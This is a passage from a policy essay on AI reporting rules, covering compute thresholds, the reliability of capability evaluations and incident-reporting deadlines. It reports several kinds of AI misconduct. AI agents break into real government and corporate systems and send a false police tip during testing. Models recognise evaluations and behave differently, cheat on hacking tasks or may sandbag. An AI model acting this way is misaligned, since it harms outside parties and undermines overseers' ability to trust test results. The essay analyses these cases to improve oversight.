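| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
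| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Doesn't say |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No | Doesn't say |
| Training reward models | No | Doesn't say |
| Failed experiments | No, if they only taught the staff something | Doesn't say |
| Safety tests | No | Doesn't say |

The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, even if the developer discards the data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the computation for all 100.

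The exception for distillation is probably the most important. A company could train a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it only internally, and distil it into a student model with 2 × 10^25. Under the EU guidelines, the student's total would exclude the teacher's training. The same might well be true under California's law, since a student is a new model rather than a modified version of its teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation.

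In the EU, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out its training compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.

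SB 53 seems to have a gap when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is over 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Under a literal reading, neither company qualifies, so nobody has to report anything about the model.

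### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The statement comes from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for its formula. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

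The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion that cites a clarification on Twitter. There, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of this kind, revised his guess that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks that Anthropic may have used half as much hardware as he had assumed, and 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. Each change halves his estimate, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10^25, below California's threshold.

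Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold is enough. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded it. But most of the law's duties, including incident reporting, apply only to frontier models. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their other models.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, is one of Anthropic's small models. If it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic would have had no duty to report under SB 53 even if the tip had led to a death. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the law wouldn't require a less careful developer to do so. The New York and Illinois laws probably have the same weakness.

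SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so it could still cover some of these models. A company might train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then produce two updated versions, each by training the previous version for another 2 × 10^25. The second update would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though no single stage was. Nesov thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI extend older models in this way. Whether a particular Claude model is covered may therefore depend on whether Anthropic added up its training compute as the statute requires.

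The disclosure changes much less in Europe, because a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is far above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model, so the total grows with each update. But even a lower threshold can become outdated. Nesov guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 let a developer reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. If the compute needed fell that much every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years.

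### How a proxy loses its meaning

COVID-19 case counts also became a worse proxy while governments were basing thresholds on them. In 2021 the CDC classed transmission in a county as "high" if it had at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, or if at least 10% of tests came back positive. As home tests spread, 100 reported cases represented more infections than before. Vaccines and the milder Omicron variant made each infection less likely to put someone in hospital. The share of positive tests also changed meaning, because people who had already tested positive at home were more likely to get a laboratory test. In February 2022 the CDC introduced a new scale that relied heavily on hospital admissions, which were closer to what officials wanted to know.

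The number of operations has the same problem, because it can stay constant while the capability it represents goes up. One example is reasoning training, a kind of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered. Tools such as a web browser can improve a model's performance further without any extra training.

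Unlike a virus, a developer can also change its behavior to avoid a reporting threshold. It could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or put more effort into distillation and other methods the rules don't cover.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast predates Kaplan's disclosure, and if the estimates behind it were too high, the forecast may be too. Still, a regulator could have to supervise hundreds of models while missing some of the most capable ones.

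### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would probably bring in most of the models Kaplan described, and it would also bring in many well behind the frontier. The legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, though it accepted that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Regulators could instead change the threshold. Epoch AI concluded from its projections of model numbers that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lower them. Both arguments are sound, but no single threshold can address both, because the most capable models no longer always take the most compute to train.

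The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold or add other indicators without a new law, but in California only the legislature can make such changes. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, and it has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders could verify it. A company can estimate compute well enough before training to tell whether it will be covered, but Nesov's fourfold revision suggests that outsiders would struggle to verify the figure.

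Legislators care about capability, so they could base the threshold on it. Epoch AI has an index that puts models on a common scale of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Capability also can't be measured until there is a model to test, which may be too late if developers are supposed to know their duties in advance.

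Company size is easier to check. SB 53 already uses revenue to identify large developers, and revenue remains meaningful when training methods improve. However, a laboratory funded by investors can train a very capable model before it has sold anything. A revenue test alone would also cover supermarkets and airlines that use AI but don't develop it.

Data centres could report the use of their chips. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it often can't tell whether the customer is training one large model, training ten small ones or answering users' questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip hours and type of work for everything they run. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade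 it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Such reports don't require anyone to work out which operations belong to which model. They show how much a company is investing in more capable AI, but not which of its models is dangerous.

California may rely less on thresholds in the future. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

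### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they don't have to identify dangerous models by themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to find models that might be risky, which developers would then have to report to the regulator and test. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, would determine what precautions the developer has to take. Epoch AI also thinks compute can still help identify which models deserve scrutiny, since the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear first in models that take a great deal of it. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

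Doctors use screening tests in a similar way. A cheap test can produce many false alarms if a better one follows, but it mustn't miss many real cases. By that standard, 10^26 is too high, since most of one leading developer's models from 2026 fall below it. A threshold of 10^25 would be safer, as long as crossing it required only a short notification at first. The rules also need another way to cover models that the threshold misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

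California could close much of its gap by applying its incident rules to every general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, without changing the 10^26 threshold. One model above the threshold would then be enough to cover the developer's others, and nobody would have to work out each model's training compute before reporting an incident. The rules still wouldn't cover a company whose models were all below the threshold.

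California could also ask for the figures. Developers that notify the European Commission are expected to give their estimate to two significant figures and explain how they made it, so the Commission should already have had numbers for many of the models that outsiders were misjudging. California's Department of Technology closed public comments on its definitions in June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

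## Reporting what a model can do

A compute threshold can at best identify which models to test. How much a regulator learns from the tests depends on how often they give the wrong answer.

Doctors describe a diagnostic test by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the test finds, as with a case definition, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Both measures make sense for a capability evaluation if the "condition" is a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help.

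Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have this ability and the test has a specificity of 95%, so 855 of the other 900 correctly test negative. The table uses invented numbers to compare a fairly good test with a poor one.

| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that test positive | 60 | 20 |
| Dangerous models that test negative | 40 | 80 |
| Other models that test negative | 855 | 855 |
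| All negative results | 895 | 935 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result | 4.5% | 8.6% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A negative result from the better test more than halves that chance, but one from the poorer test lowers it only to 8.6%, which should barely change a regulator's assessment. Yet a developer could report either result as "we found no dangerous capability."

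The starting probability matters too, and for AI models nobody knows it. If a model's predecessor came close to having the ability, the chance that the new model has it might be 50%. A negative result from the better test would still leave a chance of about 30%.

### The laboratory that missed thousands of infections

In September 2021, people in south-west England began testing positive for COVID-19 on a rapid test, then negative on the laboratory test that was supposed to confirm it. Officials trusted the laboratory test more, and England's case figures left out a positive rapid test if a laboratory test within 72 hours came back negative. Each laboratory error could therefore remove a real case from the count.

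Officials suspended work at the laboratory, which a private company ran in Wolverhampton, on 12 October. By then it had wrongly told an estimated 43,000 people that they were negative. The UK Health Security Agency later revised the estimate to about 39,000 and traced the errors to staff who had set the wrong cutoff between positive and negative results.

*Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative* (Fetzer, 2021) estimates how many further infections resulted from the errors. It compares the 13 districts that seemed worst affected with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of districts outside the South West. The weights make the mix closely match the 13 districts before the errors began, on measures such as recent cases, vaccination and testing.

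While the laboratory was making its errors, the 13 districts recorded 12,971 fewer cases than the synthetic control. In the month after it stopped, they recorded 20,853 more, which would be 1.6 extra infections for every missed case. But some of the later cases were probably the same people taking another test. If every missed case turned up again this way, only 7,882 of the later cases were new infections, or 0.6 per missed case. Applying that range to all 43,000 people gives between 25,800 and 68,800 additional infections.

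The range is wide, and Fetzer had to identify the affected districts from reports by local people because the government had not published a list. Some districts in the comparison group probably received false negatives too, which would make his estimate too low, while extra testing after the error became known would make it too high. But such a sharp reversal in the same districts is hard to reconcile with the government's position at the time that the errors had not caused the rise in infections.

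A false negative can be worse than no test, because people act on it. Someone with a cough who would have stayed at home without a test might go to work after a negative result. Similarly, a developer that wrongly concludes from testing that its model can't help with a cyberattack may release it with weaker safeguards than it would have used without testing.

The errors were discovered because people had taken two different tests and the results disagreed. The share of positive rapid tests that the laboratory contradicted rose from about 9% to 18%, and outside experts could see this in official statistics. AI developers could also measure the same ability with two different kinds of test and investigate whenever the results conflict.

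### Different tests answer different questions

PCR tests, the kind the Wolverhampton laboratory ran, detect the virus's genetic material. They are very sensitive, but a person can keep testing positive for weeks after they stop being infectious. Rapid tests detect proteins from the virus, called antigens. They miss more infections, but a positive result usually means the person is carrying enough virus to infect others. Antibody tests detect the body's immune response, which typically takes a week or more to appear and can also come from a vaccine. They can help show how many people have ever caught the virus, but they can't show who needs to isolate now. A recovering patient could correctly test positive on PCR, negative for antigens and positive for antibodies on the same day.

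Capability evaluations differ in similar ways. A written virology quiz measures a model's knowledge, and a practical exercise with tools measures what it can do by itself. To measure how much a model helps a person, researchers can give two groups of novices the same task and let only one group use the model.

Safeguards also change what a test measures. If a model refuses to help with an attack while its filters are on, the filters may be working well, but the result is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them. Results with safeguards on are useful for judging the product customers will use, while results with safeguards off are more useful for judging what would happen if someone stole the weights.

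### What makes a test miss an ability

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability. Much of it involves scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and helps it work through a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that scaffolding remains a key factor in what the most advanced systems can do (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, as summarised in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*). An evaluator who gives the model a plain prompt and no tools may therefore miss an ability that a determined criminal would find.

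Giving a model realistic tools can be dangerous, though. AISI used to allow internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In nine of 43 runs of one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This was the right decision, but it may have made the tests less sensitive. If a model scores lower in November than its predecessor did in July, the new restrictions could be the reason.

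Evaluators can also stop testing too soon. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, one attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the ability, ten have a 40% chance and 50 have a 92% chance. An attacker who can try thousands of times will almost certainly succeed. If an evaluator sees no successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

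When a test has become so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks, running it more times won't show further increases in ability. This happened to one of the best-known measures of AI capability, the time horizon used by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original time-horizon measure mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

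METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. Replacing a test that has become too easy for models is expensive, partly because people have to do the tasks too. A LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than $1 million.

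Many important abilities have no answer key either. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year earlier. The result of such a test depends on the judges as well as the model, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

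*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single time horizon.

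### Models that recognise a test

AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which a virus cannot do. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of a pre-release alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives this figure, as does a Chinese news report about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

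A model might recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise, so the 96% figure doesn't show by itself that the results are wrong. But a small experiment suggests that recognition can change behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

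Anthropic measures test recognition in another way, by examining a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, it found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changes. The objection is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect to correct for it.

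All of this evidence concerns how models behave, rather than what they can do. In a capability evaluation, a model might recognise the test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the model could hold back every time. METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that, in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check works only if the model's reasoning is visible and honest. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

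A capability evaluation can also give a false positive. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. A model that finds the answers instead of solving the tasks gets a score that overstates its ability. But cheating may also require skill. If OpenAI's agents had handed in the answers they were looking for on Hugging Face, their test scores would have been meaningless, but the break-in was good evidence that they could hack.

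Laboratories measure a test's sensitivity by running it on samples known to be positive. Evaluators could similarly train a copy of a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then check whether a separate team finds it. This estimate would be approximate, since a model that learned to hide abilities on its own might do so differently, but it would give readers some idea of how much to trust a negative result.

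### What a capability report should contain

A reader can't interpret a test result without knowing how the evaluators obtained it. A useful report would include at least the following.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | The developer may have trained the model further since the test |
| Safeguards on or off | Otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of ability |
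| Tools, scaffolding and internet access | A model with fewer tools than an attacker has will seem weaker |
| Number of attempts and successes | No successes in ten attempts is weak evidence |
| Effort, including staff time and computing budget | A short test by non-specialists is less likely to find an ability |
| Uncertainty, and whether the test has become too easy | A single score can hide a range from five hours to 66 |
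| Signs of cheating or test recognition, and their estimated effect | Either one can make the score misleading |
| Who ran the test, what they could see and what the developer removed | Evaluators with little access may miss important evidence |

Here is an invented entry: "The 3 November version had no successes in 200 attempts at 20 hacking tasks, with filters off and no internet access. Two specialists spent three weeks improving the scaffolding." From this, a reader can work out that the average success rate on those tasks is probably below about 1.5%, and that someone with internet access might do better.

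SB 53 requires much less. Large developers don't have to state in their published risk summaries how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use or whether its safeguards were on. The law also sets no format for the confidential summaries about internal use. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a duty to report on an assessment achieves little if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

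The EU's code of practice is considerably stricter. Developers that sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least as good as that of people who might realistically misuse the model, and must try to prevent sandbagging. Their reports to the AI Office must include random samples of the inputs and outputs from each important test. An official reading these samples can notice, for example, that the model failed because a tool was broken. The public generally can't see the samples because the full reports are confidential.

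Much of the most detailed public information is in system cards, the long documents that developers publish with new models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the card for Mythos 5.2, which covers biological threats, hacking and attempts to hijack agents, and includes METR's findings on the model's capabilities. But each company decides what to put in its cards, so one may give the number of attempts while another gives only a percentage. Even a long card can omit something essential, such as how the model's results are affected when it recognizes that it is being tested.

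METR's reviews show how an evaluator can be open about its limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by explaining that they saw only the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have removed text or vetoed publication, though it did neither. The equivalent statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more worrying, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

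Regulators could also borrow the "assurance checklist" that METR used for GPT-5. OpenAI answered a set of questions about the model, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A standard checklist would make omissions easier to notice, because a developer that left something out would have to leave a question blank.

### Reporting on a schedule

If a developer has to report only when it releases a model, the report can arrive after its staff have been using the model for months. The developer also has to finish its tests just when it most wants to launch. Arnold and Llerena, citing METR, argue that periodic reports would save time and reduce the pressure to rush. A periodic report can also cover models the developer hasn't released and may never release.

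Some regular reporting already happens. SB 53's summaries about internal use are normally due every three months. The EU's code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities haven't changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a public example, covers unreleased models, lists changes to the company's rules since the last report, and acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

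The right reporting interval depends on how fast models improve. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, the best models' time horizon grows about 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year. An annual report would be badly out of date for most of the year. Reporting every three months seems reasonable for the most capable models, although testing that often would be a lot of work for developers and evaluators.

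Scheduled reports can't fully replace reports at release, since a company could file its report one day and launch a new model the next. A short notice at release, with the results so far, would cover the time until the next full report. The schedule should also include older models still in use, because better scaffolding can make a model more capable without further training.

Evaluators should retest one older model under the new conditions and include the results in each report. Medical laboratories similarly run some samples on both the old machine and the new one when they change equipment. If AISI reran its hacking tests on Mythos 5 with the new limits on internet access, any large drop in the score would probably come from the limits, since the model is the same. Evaluators could then roughly adjust for the change when they compare newer models with older ones.

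## Deadlines, channels and what the receiver does with a report

An accurate report is of little use if it doesn't reach someone who can act on it in time. In the autumn of 2020, laboratories in England reported thousands of COVID-19 cases that then went missing between two government systems.

### England's spreadsheet failure

Laboratories sent positive results to Public Health England, England's public health agency at the time. The agency added them to the official count and passed them to contact tracers, who asked each infected person for the names of recent close contacts and urged those contacts to isolate. Part of this process used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Once a file was full, it left out further cases.

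Staff discovered the problem on the night of 2 October. Over eight days, 15,841 cases, between 15% and 20% of all new cases, had not reached the tracers. The infected people still received their results, so they knew to isolate, but about 48,000 of their contacts had heard nothing from the tracers. When officials added the missing cases, the daily count for England jumped from an average of 4,853 in the previous week to 21,140 on 4 October.

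Some districts had many late cases and others had few, depending on whose records happened to fall beyond the row limit. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, treated this as a natural experiment and compared 315 districts before and after the failure. If two districts had similar epidemics until late September, and infections then rose faster in the one with more late cases, the delay in tracing is a likely reason. They found that the number of late cases in a district was unrelated to its population's characteristics or the earlier course of its epidemic, which supports the idea that the delays were random.

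Fetzer and Graeber estimate that the failure led to between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. They advise against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread across district borders and epidemics don't grow in a straight line.

The evidence that the delay did harm is much stronger than the evidence about how much harm it did, and other research gives further reason to doubt the size of the effect. Even the lower estimate implies eight extra infections for every late case, while Fetzer's later study of the Wolverhampton laboratory found at most 1.6 for every missed case. That laboratory had wrongly told infected people that they were negative, which ought to be worse than tracing their contacts late. Conditions were different in 2021, when many people had been vaccinated. But a paper endorsed by the British government's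 scientific advisers in September 2020 also concluded that contact tracing was having only a marginal effect on transmission.

Comparing the number of cases laboratories sent with the number added to the tracers' database would probably have revealed the failure on the first day. A program can do this automatically and raise an alarm if, for example, laboratories send 1,000 cases and the database grows by only 940. The check requires no knowledge of the disease.

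### Faxes, backlogs and mixed tests

In the United States, many clinics and laboratories still sent results by fax in 2020. In Houston, the county health department's fax machine printed hundreds of pages at a time, and staff had to sort them and type in the details. Electronic reporting could fail too. That August, days after California's governor announced that cases were falling, state officials disclosed that computer problems had created a backlog of up to 300,000 records, some of them for other diseases.

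Some health departments also combined results that meant different things. In May 2020, journalists found that the CDC and several states were counting antibody tests, which can show a past infection, together with tests for a current one. Suppose a state runs 1,000 tests for current infection and 100 are positive, then adds 1,000 antibody tests of which 30 are positive. The combined share of positive tests is 6.5% rather than 10%, and the state appears to have run twice as many tests for current infection as it did.

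Readers often couldn't find out where a state's numbers came from. *Multi-level quality assessment of United States COVID-19 epidemiological surveillance* (Irgens, O'Neill and Ruiz, 2025) examined the public dashboards of the 50 states and the District of Columbia in the summer of 2020. Of these dashboards, 56.8% didn't name the sources of their data, such as hospitals or testing sites. On a given day, 84.3% showed a different number of cases from the CDC's figure for the same state, and 68.6% showed a different number of deaths.

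These mismatches may be less serious than they sound, because a difference of a single case counted as a mismatch, and two agencies that update their figures at different hours will often disagree a little. The lack of named sources is more serious, because without them readers couldn't work out why the figures disagreed. The states published quickly, updating every dashboard daily, but didn't explain what they were publishing. When Irgens and colleagues checked five of the states again in February 2022, three named their sources and three matched the CDC's case count.

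American laboratories that report electronically can attach standard codes to each result, including one that identifies the type of test. If everyone uses the codes, a computer can separate antibody tests from other tests. AI incident reports could also use codes for the type of event, the model version and whether the model was in testing or in public use.

### Three clocks

Three clocks measure the time between an AI incident and public knowledge of it. The detection clock runs from the event until the developer discovers it. The notification clock runs from discovery until the developer tells the affected organisation or an authority. The disclosure clock runs from that notification until the public finds out. Three incidents from 2026 show how much the split between these periods can vary.

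On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model came across a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and used the site's tip form to pose as a possible witness. It had been instructed not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records only after that, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

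The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it seems to have passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that the company discovered it more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, Anthropic then took less than three weeks to notify the police, and a stricter notification deadline could not have shortened the delay by more than that.

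OpenAI took longer to notify the affected agency after documenting an incident in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a search of past runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later.

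The notice went to an email address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and read the notice almost 36 hours after it arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before sending a full account, and accepted that it should have passed on its early findings sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had handled the incident badly.

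The timeline of Google's case is less clear. In May, its Gemini model was given a hacking exercise against a fictional company that happened to share a name with a real one. It broke into three real companies, in one case by guessing passwords. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the contractor running the test, says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after a newspaper reported them. Google says it contacted the three companies, but not when.

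| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police tip | More than two months | Less than three weeks | 2 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Google's three break-ins | Two to three months, if Google first learned of them from Irregular | Not public | Unknown, because the notification date isn't public |

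TechSpot's headline for *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Google "kept it quiet for months". That is fair if Google knew about the break-ins in May. If it learned of them from Irregular, it kept quiet for less than two months, and the earlier part of the delay was a failure to notice. Late detection and late disclosure need different remedies, and without a detection date nobody outside Google can tell which problem to fix.

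### Which clock each deadline covers

Nearly all the deadlines in AI law limit how long a developer can take to report an incident once it knows about it. California allows 15 days from discovery, Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns of the incident, and the EU code allows two to 15 days from when the developer learns that its model was involved. New York also allows 72 hours, but the period starts later, once the developer has determined that the event meets the legal definition.

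Suppose the Medicare break-in had been reportable under all three state laws and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. Illinois would have required a report by 15 August and California by 27 August. In New York, OpenAI could have argued that it was still investigating and hadn't yet determined anything. In that case, the 72 hours might not have started by the time it wrote to Services Australia.

None of these reports would have gone to Australia, though. The state laws and the AI Act direct reports to public authorities in their own jurisdictions and don't require developers to warn an organisation that their agent broke into, so a developer could meet every deadline while the victim remained unaware. Privacy laws may require a warning if personal data leaks, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of that in the Medicare case. Developers should have to notify the victim too, usually before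 the authority, because the victim may need to close a security hole.

No reporting deadline limits how long a company takes to detect an incident. A legislature can't order a company to report something it doesn't know, but it can require the company to look. It could, for example, give developers a week to review every test run in which an agent had internet access. Much of that review can be automated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

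The rules also set no deadline for making individual incidents public. California will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Some delay is justified, because announcing a security hole before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations involved, partly for this reason and partly because they asked not to be named. But the delay needs an end date. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often give the owner 90 days to fix it before they publish, and a similar limit could work for AI incidents.

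### A short notice first

OpenAI's wish to finish its investigation before writing to Australia is understandable. An early notice can be wrong, and a company may worry about alarming a government over something trivial. But Services Australia didn't need a complete account to start checking its server. OpenAI could probably have sent something like this on 12 August:

"On 19 June one of our agents ran commands on your statistics server without permission. The agent is no longer running. We don't yet know everything it read. Please keep your server logs. You can reach our security team on this number at any hour."

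The EU's code of practice provides for an initial report, regular updates and a final report. Updates matter because the first report often understates the incident. OpenAI's email concerned the Medicare portal, but by the end of September the company had named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). If a law requires only one report, the authority may be left with that incomplete account.

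The receiver should also acknowledge every notice. OpenAI would then have known to call someone if no acknowledgement came within a few hours. For disease outbreaks, the WHO can always call a country's National Focal Point. Each government could name an equivalent office for AI incidents and publish its phone number. With such an office, OpenAI wouldn't have had to choose an address, and Services Australia wouldn't have found the email a day late.

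### Common formats and preserved records

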